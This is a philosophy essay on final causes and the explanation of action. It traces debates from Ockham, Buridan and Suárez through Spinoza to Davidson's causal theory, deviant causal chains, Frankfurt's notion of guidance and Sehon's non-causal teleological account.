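Ockham could no longer use Avicenna's way out of the dilemma, so he rejected the premise that what does not exist cannot cause anything. He held that a thing's nonexistence keeps it from being a cause only if nobody loves or desires it either. For an end to move an agent is just for the agent to love the end and act for its sake, and people can love what does not exist. Nothing passes from the end to the agent, which is why Ockham, using Aristotle's word, called the movement metaphorical. He compared loving with thinking, since someone can think of a rose as a real flower even when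 there are no roses. Pasnau finds this more plausible than Avicenna's account. We speak of fearing and desiring the future, and he thinks being motivated by it is no more mysterious.

Ockham also thought that, without faith, we can prove that something acts for an end only if it could have acted differently in the same circumstances. A woman may go left or right at the same corner, depending on what she wants. Fire always heats, so the question of what it heats for "has no place".

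The comparison with fear does not support Ockham's view enough. A man who fears a flood may move his furniture upstairs, but if the flood never comes, it would be odd to call it a cause of the move. Ockham said elsewhere that something is truly a cause if the effect occurs when it is present and does not occur when it is absent. Future health fails this test, because a man who walks for his health does so whether or not he later becomes healthy.

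Buridan, who taught in the arts faculty at Paris, made a similar objection. He began with how people ordinarily explain their actions, such as an old woman who says she is going to church to hear mass or to the market to buy a tunic. He did not want to dismiss such natural explanations, but he could not see how something that does not exist could cause something that does. He thought an effect must depend on its cause. A doctor's desire to heal Socrates does not depend on Socrates's recovery, since the doctor can have the desire even if Socrates cannot be healed.

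Buridan concluded that some ends are causes and others are not. When a man builds a house for himself, the house is an effect of the work, so it cannot be a cause of the work. But the man exists before the work starts and can direct it, so he can be both an end and a cause. This is close to Aristotle's distinction between the aim of an action and its beneficiary, except that Buridan lets only the beneficiary be a cause. Buridan thought everything exists for God's sake, which makes God the same kind of end as the man.

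Buridan restates ordinary explanations that name an aim as explanations that name a desire. Strictly, the old woman should say that she wants to hear mass. Similarly, he says that a swallow builds its nest because of its nature, the season and God. In his view, we say that it builds for its young only because we know more about the young than about the real causes.

This avoids the dilemma, but it gives up most of what the old woman meant. She is the beneficiary of both trips, so her being the beneficiary cannot explain why she went to church one day and to the market another. Her desire to hear mass, which is an efficient cause, explains that. According to *Buridan's Radical View of Final Causality and Its Influence* (2023), three later thinkers who discussed Buridan, the last of whom died in 1531, all understood that he had rejected final causality, even though he still spoke of ends.

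Pasnau judges that Buridan wins the argument with Ockham, but thinks that another reply was available. Buridan always treats the end as something particular, such as the recovery of one patient, Socrates. In this other reply, the doctor's end is health in general, considered as an ideal. That ideal does not depend on what happens to Socrates, and the doctor could not intend to heal him without grasping it. The reply also fits people who have no particular result in mind, such as a doctor who looks for a cure to save patients she will never meet. But anyone who accepts it has to say what sort of thing an ideal is, and Pasnau is not sure that saving final causes is worth the trouble. Ockham could not have accepted it, because he did not believe in such general things.

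### Suárez's metaphorical motion

Suárez was certain that ends are real causes but admitted that how they cause is very obscure. As Schmid (2022) explains in *Francisco Suárez on Causation*, Suárez held that a cause of any kind must give being to something else. To count as a cause, then, an end would have to do more than make an action intelligible.

Suárez first points out that many ends already exist while people act for them. The person who benefits from an action usually exists already, and so does God, whom believers act well in order to see. A believer still has something to pursue because she does not yet see God. An end that someone has reached can also still have an effect, since a good gives its owner pleasure. The dilemma remains only where the attainment of an end causes a desire for that attainment. In such cases, he says, it is enough for the end to be present to the agent's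 thought and judgement.

He also corrects the absurd idea that health, as an end, causes itself. It causes a desire for health, the desire leads to treatment, and the treatment produces health.

Suárez still has to explain how something in a person's thoughts can cause a desire. He denies that the intellect pushes the will by judging something good, because he thinks that nothing inside or outside a person forces the will to act. In *Suárez on the Will as a Two-Way Power*, Perler (2026) describes the intellect as a servant who makes proposals and the will as a master who decides what to do with them. The intellect produces judgements and the will produces its own acts. They normally agree because they belong to one soul, but neither acts on the other as an efficient cause.

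*De causa finali in communi* then considers several accounts of the end's causality. Cajetan, a commentator on Aquinas, had said that for an end to cause something is simply for that thing to happen for the end's sake, and that nobody can explain this further. Suárez replies that this describes how the action is related to the end but not what the end contributes. Sight, for example, exists for the sake of seeing even when a person is asleep, so on Cajetan's account seeing would be causing the power of sight even then.

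Other writers thought that a good thing first stirs the will, which then freely accepts or refuses it, and that this stirring is the metaphorical motion. This matches a familiar experience, but Suárez objects that before the will acts, there is a judgement in the intellect and nothing new in the will that the end could have caused. His opponents might reply that the will first feels a faint inclination. But a faint inclination is already an act of the will, so it is one of the effects that the metaphorical motion was supposed to explain.

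Suárez concludes that the metaphorical motion is the act of will itself, considered in relation to the end, and not something that comes before it. When the walker wills to be healthy, her single act has two causes. Insofar as her will produces the act, it is an instance of efficient causation, and insofar as the good she wills draws the act from her, it is an instance of final causation. Suárez describes the good as an object that "allures the will and attracts it", in Schmid's translation. He calls this motion metaphorical because the good does not produce anything as fire produces heat, but he says explicitly that he does not mean it is unreal.

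He argues that a single event can belong to two kinds of causation, using examples his readers already accepted. When fire heats water, the fire's heating the water and the water's being heated are the same change. That change belongs to efficient causation as the fire's action and to material causation as something the water undergoes. Nobody concludes from this that either the fire or the water has no part in it.

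The end directly causes only the act of will. If someone wills to write a letter and then writes it, her will moves her hand as an efficient cause. Suárez says that the end does not have to move her twice, once to will the writing and once to write, because the willing and the writing are so closely connected that a single attraction accounts for both.

This gives Suárez a more careful answer to the dilemma than Scotus had. Suárez holds that an end's causing must be real, even if the end itself exists only as an object of thought. Some people said that the causing, too, needs to exist only in thought, but he replies that someone can think about a good, and even about its attraction, without willing it. The causing consists in the dependence of the act of will on the good, and this dependence belongs to the act, which exists. So a real act can depend on a good that does not yet exist outside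 thought.

Scholars still dispute whether that makes the end a cause. According to Schmid, Tad Schmaltz thinks Suárez eliminated final causes, Vincent Carraud and others think he reduced them to efficient causes, and Sydney Penner defends him against both charges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francisco Suárez* lists evidence on each side. Suárez says that the word "cause" applies most properly to efficient causes and that an end causes nothing unless an efficient cause acts, but he also says that efficient causes would not act without ends. *Suárez on the Influx or Causality of the Final Cause* (2025) defends him by arguing that the end's causality is a real component of the action, simultaneous with the efficient causality.

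The defence is convincing as a reading of Suárez, because he says plainly that the motion is real, but it does not fully answer Buridan. Buridan could agree that the walker's act of will is directed at health and still ask why that direction should be attributed to a second cause, when it might just be a feature of the act the will produced.

### Absent goods and apparent goods

Perler's reading gives Suárez a reply to Buridan. Suppose a beggar asks you for money, and you see that he needs help and that you can spare some, so you judge that you should help him. Perler says that you not only understand this judgement but also feel drawn to act on it, because you are sensitive to moral considerations. He calls this normative attraction and thinks it is what Suárez means by metaphorical motion. The attraction need not be moral. Chocolate can also attract a hungry person, because it has some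 goodness for her.

Perler compares the will and the good to a hand and a mind. When you write a letter, your hand makes the marks, but they form meaningful words only because your thoughts guide your hand. Similarly, the will produces an act of willing, and the good gives the act its content, which is what the person wills. The will could not produce an act with no content, so it needs the good, even though the good produces nothing.

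This account also explains how the will stays free. Nothing in the natural world is perfectly good, so nothing attracts the will completely, and a person can always decline. The only good a person could not refuse is God, seen clearly in the afterlife. But because any degree of goodness is enough to attract the will, a person can also choose what they judge to be worse. If you judge fruit to be better than chocolate and take the chocolate, its sweetness explains why you could want it but not why you took it instead of the fruit. Perler concedes that Suárez has no good explanation for that choice.

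Animals do not respond to goodness as such, so normative attraction does not move them. On Perler's account of Suárez, food attracts a dog physically, by its smell and shape. The dog acts for an end only because God, who cooperates in everything creatures do, has the end in view. In Aristotle's account, the thirsty dog acts for an end without this help from God.

Attraction is easiest to understand when the chocolate is on the table. If you are only thinking of buying some, no chocolate is present to attract you. Suárez replies that the intellect need only represent the chocolate as good. But then the representation seems to be what moves you, as Maier thought it was on Avicenna's account. Suárez answers this objection in *De fine hominis* (Penner's translation, 2011), a treatise on the ultimate end of human life. He grants that people sometimes want only to think about a thing, as when someone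 contemplates a rose with no wish to own it. But a sick person who wants health is not satisfied by thinking of it. Suárez concludes that the goodness of health moves her, and that her thought is only a condition for its doing so. He compares this condition to nearness. Fire must be near wood to burn it, but it burns by its heat, not its nearness.

The comparison fails where he most needs it, because a fire has to exist before anyone can bring it near the wood. Perler addresses this problem by distinguishing the act of judging from its content. The act is only an event in the mind, but the content shares the form of the thing outside, including its goodness, and so can attract the will. This amounts to Avicenna's theory that the form of a thing exists in the soul, so anyone who rejected that theory earlier has the same reason to reject it here.

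A person can also be wrong about what is good. If someone thinks greasy, unhealthy food is good for her, it is hard to see how goodness that the food does not have could attract her. Suárez, on Perler's reading, denies that her belief is enough to explain the attraction, because then a merely imagined goodness would have a real effect. His example is a man who likes to steal because he can then give alms. The theft is bad and would not attract the man if he thought of it only as theft, but he thinks of it as an act of mercy. Mercy really is good, Suárez says, so true goodness moves him, even though he is wrong to find it in this action. Likewise, the greasy food attracts someone because it really is tasty and filling.

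The food does have the good taste that attracts the eater, whereas the man is mistaken in finding mercy in his theft. The goodness of this theft therefore cannot be what attracts him. He would have to be attracted by the goodness of mercy in general, which he wrongly believes the theft shares. Schmid gives a more extreme example. For Suárez, he says, even the Holy Grail can be a final cause, provided that someone believes in it and thinks it good to find. If the Grail does not exist, it has no goodness to attract anyone, so the seeker must be drawn by something more general that he hopes to find in it. This brings Suárez close to the ideals that Pasnau recommended against Buridan, and Suárez would have to explain, as Pasnau's doctor would, how anything so general can move a particular person.

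### Spinoza's charge

Baruch Spinoza attacked final causes in the appendix to the first part of his *Ethics* (1677). He says people think all natural things act for ends because humans do. This belief "turns Nature completely upside down", because it treats a cause as an effect and puts what comes later first. His example is a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. The fall causes the death, but anyone who says the stone fell in order to kill the man uses the death to explain the fall.

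A scholastic philosopher would have answered that the death came first in God's intention. Spinoza separately objects that if God acted for an end, he would want something he lacked, and so would not be perfect. Suárez had seen this difficulty. He admitted that no end attracts God, and said that God creates out of love for his own goodness, which he already has. This protects God's perfection, but it allows final causation without metaphorical motion, which is what final causation was supposed to consist in.

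In *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984), Jonathan Bennett thought that Spinoza's charge of reversing cause and effect, if meant literally, would be "a noisy assault on a minuscule target", because hardly anyone believes that future events cause present ones. He therefore took Spinoza to be denying something most people accept, that our present thoughts about the future explain what we do now.

Pasnau replies that Spinoza's target was not minuscule. Ockham had said outright that a nonexistent thing can be a cause, and Avicenna, Aquinas and Scotus all held that the end itself, not just the thought of it, is a cause. In the appendix, Spinoza also does not argue against explaining actions by thoughts, and he accepts that human beings act for ends. On this reading, Spinoza was repeating an old objection that Buridan had already accepted. Pasnau does not think the objection refutes Ockham, because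 it depends on the assumption that every cause works as efficient causes do.

The preface to the fourth part of the *Ethics* supports Pasnau against Bennett. There Spinoza says that what people call a final cause is nothing but a human appetite, considered as the starting point of something. When we say that having somewhere to live was the final cause of a house, we mean that a man imagined the advantages of living indoors and so had an appetite to build one. The appetite is an efficient cause. This explanation refers to what the man imagined, which Spinoza should leave out if Bennett's reading is right.

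On this reduction, people still act for ends, and it is still true and informative to say that the man built in order to have somewhere to live. The appetite, like the walker's desire for health, exists before the action starts, whether or not the action succeeds. For human beings, this is essentially Buridan's translation of the old woman's answer, and Donald Davidson's account of action in terms of belief and desire is of the same kind.

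But the reduction drops the end as a cause in its own right, and with it the idea that a thing's goodness draws people to it. Spinoza says in the third part of the *Ethics* that we judge things good because we desire them, not the other way round. Suárez could have agreed that the man's desire is the efficient cause of the building work, but he would have added that shelter is worth wanting and that this helps to explain the desire. Spinoza explains the desire by earlier causes instead. He says people treat an appetite as the first cause of what they do because they usually do not know what caused the appetite.

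## Are the reasons for which we act efficient causes?

Spinoza treated the end of an action as an appetite and took it for granted that an appetite is an efficient cause. In the mid-twentieth century, many English-speaking philosophers denied this. Suppose a man kneels because he has decided to propose, as in an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*. These philosophers agreed that his decision explains why he kneels but did not think it causes him to do so.

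Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treated motives as dispositions. On his analysis, a man who boasts to a stranger out of vanity is acting in line with the general truth that, whenever he sees a chance to win admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. His vanity is not an earlier event that sets off the boast, just as the brittleness of a glass is not an event that happens before the glass breaks.

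A. I. Melden, in *Free Action* (1961), argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. We learn from experience that frost bursts pipes, and we can describe the frost without mentioning pipes. But we cannot describe the desire to turn on a light without mentioning turning on a light, and we don't need experiments to learn that people with this desire tend to turn on lights. Melden concluded that such a desire cannot cause the action.

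Anyone who accepts this logical-connection argument has to say how a reason explains an action, if not by causing it. Melden answered that the reason tells us what the action is. When a driver raises his arm and we learn that he is signalling a turn, we understand the movement as part of a practice we know, without referring to a cause.

### The primary reason

Donald Davidson attacked this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). His theory starts from the "primary reason" for an action, which consists of a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, a sense of duty and passing whims. Having a pro attitude towards an action need not involve thinking it worthwhile. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never believe, even as he gives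 in, that he ought to.

In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home and flips a switch. In doing so, he turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man has done one thing, which has four descriptions. His wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although the two are the same event. A reason therefore explains an action only under some descriptions of it. This is why the definition of a primary reason requires the agent to believe that the action, *under a particular description*, has the property he favours.

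Davidson also uses the distinction between an event and its descriptions to answer Melden. Causation holds between events, whereas logical connections hold between their descriptions. If a rock broke a window, the sentence "the cause of the breakage caused the breakage" is trivially true, but the rock still broke the window. In any case, "I wanted to turn on the light" does not entail "I turned on the light". A desire also shows itself in feelings and other actions, so it is more than a tendency to do the one thing we use it to explain.

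H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré had objected that causes involve laws and reasons do not. If a man hands over his wallet because someone threatened him, nothing follows about what he would do if someone threatened him again. Davidson agrees that there is no such law about threats, but replies that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events, perhaps in quite different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. Similarly, the laws that cover reasons and actions may be about nerves and chemicals.

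### The challenge

These replies show only that reasons could be causes. To argue that they are, Davidson points out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the woman who walks after dinner wants to be healthy and believes that walking will help, but also wants to get out of the washing-up. Either reason would make sense of the walk. If she went only to avoid the washing-up, health was a reason she had but not the reason for which she went.

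"She walked and she wanted to be healthy" can be true when "she walked because she wanted to be healthy" is false. According to Davidson, the word "because" adds that her desire to be healthy and her belief that walking would help caused her to walk. He challenges anyone who rejects this account to provide another.

Melden's account does not seem to meet the challenge. The driver could be coming to a turn, know that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, and yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. Seeing the movement as part of the practice of signalling helps only if we already know that he raised his arm in order to signal, which is what we wanted to understand.

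The argument is strong but not a proof. Davidson says the best argument for his scheme is that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", it alone promises to explain how reasons are connected with actions. Someone who found another account of "because" could accept everything he says about the woman with two reasons without accepting that reasons are efficient causes.

### From a future end to a present state

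Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, describes how a causal theorist handles explanations that mention a goal. "He turned the key to start the motor" seems to explain why he turned the key by citing something that happens afterwards. The causal theorist instead cites two states he was in before he acted, his desire for the motor to start and his belief that turning the key would start it.

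Like Spinoza's appetite, an agent's desires and beliefs exist before the action, so they explain why someone tries to start a car even if the battery is flat. Buridan explained an old woman's walk to mass in the same way. Davidson adds the woman's belief to the explanation, which accounts for her taking the road to the church rather than another.

Davidson's account of what a desire is for is also simpler than the scholastics'. When I turn on a light, I do it at a precise moment and in a particular way. But countless other ways of turning it on would have satisfied my desire, so the desire was not directed at that one event. A desire therefore does not need a future event as its object. On this account, Pasnau's doctor, who wanted health in general, needs only a desire that many different recoveries would satisfy, and not the ideal she seemed to need to aim at.

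Desires and beliefs are states, not events, so they may seem unable to trigger an action. Davidson replies that acquiring a desire or a belief is an event. In his example, a driver raises his arm to signal when he notices his turn coming up. He already wanted to arrive safely, and noticing the turn makes him signal at that moment. Aristotle gave perception much the same role in the practical syllogism.

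Some philosophers deny that reasons are mental states. Hans-Johann Glock says that the real conflict is between those who take reasons to be states of believing and desiring and those who take them to be what the agent believes or desires. The woman on her walk is thinking about health, not about her desire for it. But people also act on false beliefs. Davidson points out that if I stamp on your foot because you stamped on mine, your stamping explains mine only if I believe it happened, and that belief would explain my action just as well if it were false.

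### Deviant causal chains

In 1963, Davidson expected to be able to state what a primary reason needs, besides being a cause, for an action to be intentional, but by 1973, in "Freedom to Act", he had given up. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. These thoughts so unnerve him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief cause the very movement they would have justified, but he does not let go intentionally.

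In another case, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim to die and caused the death by doing what he thought would cause it, but most people would deny that he killed the victim intentionally.

Both cases involve deviant causal chains. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, adopts John Bishop's distinction between basic and non-basic deviance. The climber's case is basic because the chain goes wrong between his mental states and the movement of his hand, so he does not act at all. In the gunman's case, which is non-basic, the chain goes wrong after the movement. He pulls the trigger intentionally, but the killing is unintentional.

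The cases differ in whether the causal chain goes wrong before or after the action, not in whether it goes wrong inside or outside the body. Keil cites a case of Ralf Stoecker's in which a man who feels sick injects himself with a useless drug. He does it so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. The chain goes wrong inside his body, but only after he has acted, so this case belongs with the gunman's.

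Requiring an intention as well as a belief and a desire does not help, because the climber might decide to let go, and that decision might unnerve him before he can carry it out. Davidson could say only that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

One natural suggestion is that events must follow the agent's plan, which would exclude the gunman's case because he planned for a bullet, not pigs, to kill his victim. But Di Nucci (2013) argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that one can always construct a new deviant case around a more detailed plan. Suppose the plan is to hit the victim in the chest, and the bullet does so. The victim is wearing a bulletproof vest, but the impact knocks her onto a knife, which kills her.

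Not every departure from a plan is a sign of deviance. Keil compares plans to novels. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact of the matter, whereas a real shoulder either has one or does not. Plans also leave most details open, and real events fill them in. We do not fault a marksman who hits his target for failing to foresee the exact path of the bullet.

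### Proximate causation

According to Keil, Myles Brand held that a bodily movement is an action only if a mental event immediately causes the physiological process that leads to it. This condition is meant to exclude deviant causal chains such as the climber's, in which nervousness comes between his intention and the movement of his hand.

Brand calls this proximate causation. Keil objects that a gap in space and time between the mental state and the movement does not normally stop the movement from being intentional. He also cites Bishop's doubt that proximate causation makes any more sense than "proximate" points on a line. Another difficulty is that nervousness is itself partly physiological, so the climber's intention might immediately start a process that runs through a racing heart and sweating hands and ends with his grip loosening. Brand's condition would not exclude this process,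 because he has not said which kind of physiological process is the right one.

Alfred Mele's proposal is more specific. He imagines agents who can act with their bodies only when an intention to act now sends motor signals to the appropriate muscles. In these agents, any interference with the normal guidance of a movement shuts the motor system down. If an intention unnerved such an agent, he would not perform the action of dropping his partner. Mele leaves open whether human beings are built this way.

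If they are, physiologists could find out what is wrong with the climber's movement. Keil replies that they would first have to know which movements were unintentional, and that they cannot learn this from physiology alone. This is a fair point about how we identify deviant cases, but the cases may still share a physiological feature. More importantly, neither proposal helps with the gunman, because his nerves and muscles work exactly as they should and the causal chain goes wrong only after the shot.

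### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop considered what would have happened if the agent had intended something slightly different. In Bishop's version, which Keil quotes, the behaviour "would have differed correspondingly" if the intention had differed in content. Suppose the climber had intended to open his hand slowly, one finger at a time. If he had been just as nervous, his hand would have slipped in the same way, whereas a climber who lets go on purpose would have opened it slowly.

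Markus Schlosser similarly suggests that an intention must cause a movement in virtue of its content. Di Nucci objects that the climber's intention does this too. The climber grows nervous because of what he intends, and an intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him. This objection works against Schlosser's wording but is weaker against Bishop's. The content of the climber's intention explains why he trembles, but it does not control how his hand moves, so changing the details of the intention would not produce a matching change in the movement.

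We can extend the same test to the results of an action. If the gunman had aimed at someone else standing nearby, the noise would still have stampeded the pigs, and they might well have trampled the same person. When a good marksman aims at a different target, the bullet goes somewhere else. The test therefore excludes both of Davidson's cases, which proximate causation could not do.

One of Di Nucci's examples is harder for a causal theorist to handle. Ian shoots at Jen, and an invisible superhero catches the bullet halfway and steers it where Ian meant it to go. Di Nucci says that the superhero killed Jen and that Ian did not. Suppose we add that the superhero is determined to carry out whatever Ian intends. The bullet's path now varies with Ian's intention, so he passes the test. If a guidance system in the rifle had steered the bullet, we would say without hesitation that Ian killed her.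 The relevant difference seems to be that the superhero decides what to do. To exclude the case, a causal theorist would have to rule out chains that pass through another agent's decision, and would then need to explain decisions without assuming what the theory was meant to explain.

Keil objects instead that facts about what would have happened go beyond Davidson's original theory, which refers only to particular events and their causes. That is true, but a causal theorist can drop that restriction and still hold that reasons are efficient causes.

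### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt thought that all such repairs shared a mistaken starting point. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he argued that causal theories distinguish actions from other movements by earlier events, which may be over before the movement starts. On his view, the distinction depends on whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens.

Frankfurt uses "guidance" to mean a readiness to correct. He holds that behaviour is purposive when some mechanism would adjust it if anything threatened to knock it off course, even if no adjustment is ever made. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car still moves under his guidance because he is ready and able to step in.

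The appeal to guidance handles the climber's case well, since he can do nothing about his hand once it starts to slip. Di Nucci thinks it also handles the case of the gunman, who could not control the pigs. But a marksman cannot control a bullet after it leaves the barrel either, and marksmen kill people intentionally. Even some bodily movements are over too quickly to correct. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, allows these "ballistic" actions as an exception. If control over a bullet means only that it goes where one aims it, then an account based on guidance also needs something like Bishop's test.

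Frankfurt also saw that not all guidance comes from the agent. When the light fades, a mechanism adjusts the size of a person's pupils, but the person is not doing anything. We therefore need to know when the person, and not just some part of them, is guiding a movement. A causal theorist would say that the person guides it when their intentions control the adjustments.

Mele offers a causal reply of this kind about the coasting driver. He argues that the driver is satisfied with how the car is moving only because he has some desire or intention about it, and that he would not have coasted if he had not wanted to. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home. On this view, the driver lets the car roll because rolling does not interfere with getting home, and he needs no separate intention to coast.

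That answer works against a theory on which every intentional action requires an intention to do that very thing. It does not rule out mental causes, because the driver's intention to get home seems to be what would make him brake if he came to a bend. Di Nucci allows that guidance may consist of causal mechanisms and that intentions may play some causal role in it, but he denies that an action must come from a mental state that specifies it.

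Causal theorists can accept much of what is right about guidance. Alston argues that an intention continues to operate after it sets the body moving, since someone baking a cake keeps checking and correcting the work until it is done. Davidson had noted in 1963 that drivers and swimmers continually adjust what they are doing in response to new information. But the intention has to correct the movement, not just last as long as it does. The climber's intention might persist and keep him nervous, and his nervousness might keep his hand slipping.

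Guidance also does not answer Davidson's challenge. If the driver is coasting under his own guidance, we know that he is acting, but not whether he is coasting to save petrol or because he likes the quiet. Di Nucci thinks causal theorists got into trouble by trying to define intentional action and explain acting for a reason together. Even if he is right, someone who separates the two tasks must still explain what it is to act for a reason.

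### If the right way cannot be defined

George Wilson and Scott Sehon take the failure of these repairs as evidence against the causal theory itself. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, replies that they conflate two claims. One is that an action is intentional only if the agent's goals or reasons help to cause it. The other is that we can define acting for a goal in terms that do not mention goals. Deviant chains count against the second claim, but a causal theorist can give it up and keep the first.

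A comparison with perception supports Barry. Keil mentions an example from David Lewis in which the scene before a person's eyes causes a hallucination that happens to match it. The person does not see the scene, although it caused an accurate experience. It is hard to say exactly what else seeing requires, but few people would conclude that the things we see play no part in causing us to see them.

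Davidson even expected the repairs to fail. He thought that a complete statement of the right way would give us a law saying that whenever certain conditions hold, a certain kind of intentional action follows, and he argued elsewhere that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. But a definition need not yield a predictive law. A definition of drowning specifies which deaths count as drownings without predicting who will drown. Similarly, an account of the right way could specify which movements are intentional once they have happened, without predicting them. The failure of the repairs so far is better evidence for Davidson's pessimism than this argument.

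He concluded from it only that his reduction was "not definitional but ontological". When someone acts with an intention, there is no mysterious act of will in addition to the desires, beliefs and movement, but we cannot define acting with an intention in those terms. In Spinoza's terms, the builder's appetite can be all that moves him even if "for the sake of shelter" does not mean the same as "caused by an appetite for shelter".

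Davidson's answer to his own challenge is therefore less complete than it first seemed. The climber's desire to be rid of the weight caused his hand to open, but he did not let go *because* of that desire in the sense Davidson was asking about. Causation can be at most part of what "because" adds. Davidson's best guess at the rest was that the desire and belief must work through practical reasoning, in which the agent takes letting go to be a way of getting rid of the weight. The climber's hand slips because he is frightened, not as a means to anything, much as the heart in Aristotle's example pounds in response to a thought without any desire to make it pound.

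## Can goals explain actions without a causal theory?

Some philosophers base their whole account of action on the relation of means to end, without appeal to causation. On this non-causal teleological view, explaining an action by its goal does not mean citing its efficient causes. A physiologist could describe the events that make the after-dinner walker's legs move, but what she is walking for is a different question.

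George Wilson, in *The Intentionality of Human Action* (1989), starts from the fact that agents direct their movements at things. Someone who reaches for a cup directs her hand at it in order to drink. Wilson takes this directedness as basic and does not think we can break it down into mental states that cause a movement. According to Capraru's *Why are people often rational?*, though, Wilson allows that reasons might cause actions, and mainly denies that causation is part of what we mean when we say that someone acted for a reason.

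G. F. Schueler's *Reasons and Purposes* (2003) starts from deliberation. Someone deciding whether to go to a coffee house may weigh the chance of seeing a friend against the work waiting in her office. If she decides to go and see the friend, that is the purpose of her trip, and we explain the trip by stating that purpose. Schueler distinguishes purposes from functions, which we can infer from how a thing is built. We can learn from a body's organisation that some of its processes keep its temperature steady, but we cannot learn from a hand's structure that its owner is moving it to turn on a light.

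Sehon (2005), in *Teleological Realism*, starts from the standpoint of someone trying to understand another person. He holds that behaviour has whatever goal makes the best rational sense of it. His version of the non-causal view is the most fully worked out, and most recent debate has been about it.

### Sehon's principles

Sehon thinks two principles hold of anything that acts for goals, given its circumstances, what it knows and its other mental states:

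- Agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals.
- Agents have goals that are of value.

Sehon uses these to derive two instructions for an interpreter. We should look for a goal that the behaviour would be the best way of achieving, and for the most valuable goal at which the behaviour could be directed, relying in both cases on what else we know about the agent. Sehon is adapting Davidson's principle of charity, under which interpreters should take people to be as rational as possible. He adds that an interpretation should also be simple and should not force us to revise everything we believe about the person.

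One of his examples shows why he needs this addition. Paul installs a new car battery and connects the cables in such a way that they burn through. If we considered only this behaviour, we might conclude that he was trying to ruin the battery, since it was a very effective way to do so. But then we would have to explain why he wanted to ruin his own new battery, and nothing else he does suggests that he would. It is simpler to suppose that he wanted the car to start and made a mistake about the cables. This interpretation makes Paul look less competent in this one task but more rational overall. It also implies that he would have followed a wiring diagram if someone had shown him one.

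In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland objects that many reasons are not goals. If a friend waves at a man, he may wave back because she waved, not to achieve anything further. People comfort a child who has fallen off her bicycle because she needs comforting, and some people swim in the morning just because they enjoy it. Stoutland thinks Sehon confuses describing an action with explaining it. Saying that the man was waving describes what he was doing, but he did it because his friend waved at him.

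Sehon discusses a similar case, in which a man does something because a woman lied to him. Sehon replies that her lie does not make sense of what the man did until we know what he was trying to accomplish. That is true if the man slammed a door, since he might have done so to frighten her or to keep her out. The reply is less convincing for the wave, because we already know what the man was doing and the explanation only has to add the friend's greeting. Sehon could say that the man waved to return the greeting, but this goal is hardly distinct from the wave itself.

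### Norm and the Martians

Alfred Mele, who favours a causal theory, tests the teleological view with an imagined case. Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind to find out what he intends, paralyse his body, and then move it up the ladder with electrical jolts to his muscles. Climbing is a sensible way to reach a goal that Norm has and values, so Sehon's principles seem to imply that he is climbing the ladder to get his hat. Mele thinks that Norm is not acting at all, because the Martians are moving him.

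Although the Martians control Norm's body, its movements would still change if his goal changed. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they let go of him and he returns to normal, so his body would not have kept climbing if he had decided to leave the hat where it was. A teleologist therefore cannot reply that Norm's behaviour, unlike goal-directed behaviour, would stay the same if his goal changed.

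Sehon instead accepts that Norm is acting. Suppose that Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger on the trigger. Sehon believes that we would hold Norm fully responsible, and that this is evidence that Norm acted. He also describes Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors put a device in the finger and another in her brain, which detects when she is about to move the finger. A computer then makes it move as she had planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like any of her other actions.

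The appeal to responsibility does not help him much, because anyone who thinks that the Martians squeezed the trigger will deny that Norm is responsible for squeezing it. Jane's case is more persuasive, although some would say that she only forms the intention and the computer moves her finger. But even if Jane does move her finger, Norm may not be climbing, because the Martians, unlike her computer, choose to go along with his plan and could have chosen otherwise. The superhero who steers Ian's bullet to its target raised the same difficulty for causal theorists. Both sides therefore need to explain what happens when another agent's decision comes between an intention and its result.

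Mele also has a more general reply to teleologists who rely on what the agent would have done. Even if every such test suggests that the hat was the goal of the climbing, it does not follow that Norm directed his body at the hat. To know that, Mele argues, we would have to know what led him to direct it there, and facts about what would have happened must rest on something that is actually the case. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, suspects that this only repeats the causal theorist's demand for a cause. That is a fair response to the general argument, but it does not answer the example, because people can doubt that Norm is climbing the ladder without having any theory of action.

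The example becomes harder for Sehon if the Martians start moving Norm's body up the ladder before he has even thought of climbing it. Sehon grants that Norm is not acting in this version. Norm would be astonished to find himself walking towards the ladder, and we can't make sense of his astonishment if we say that he was going there to get his hat. But astonishment is not a reliable test, because someone deep in thought may be amazed to find himself standing by the stove even though the smell of fresh cookies makes sense of his going there.

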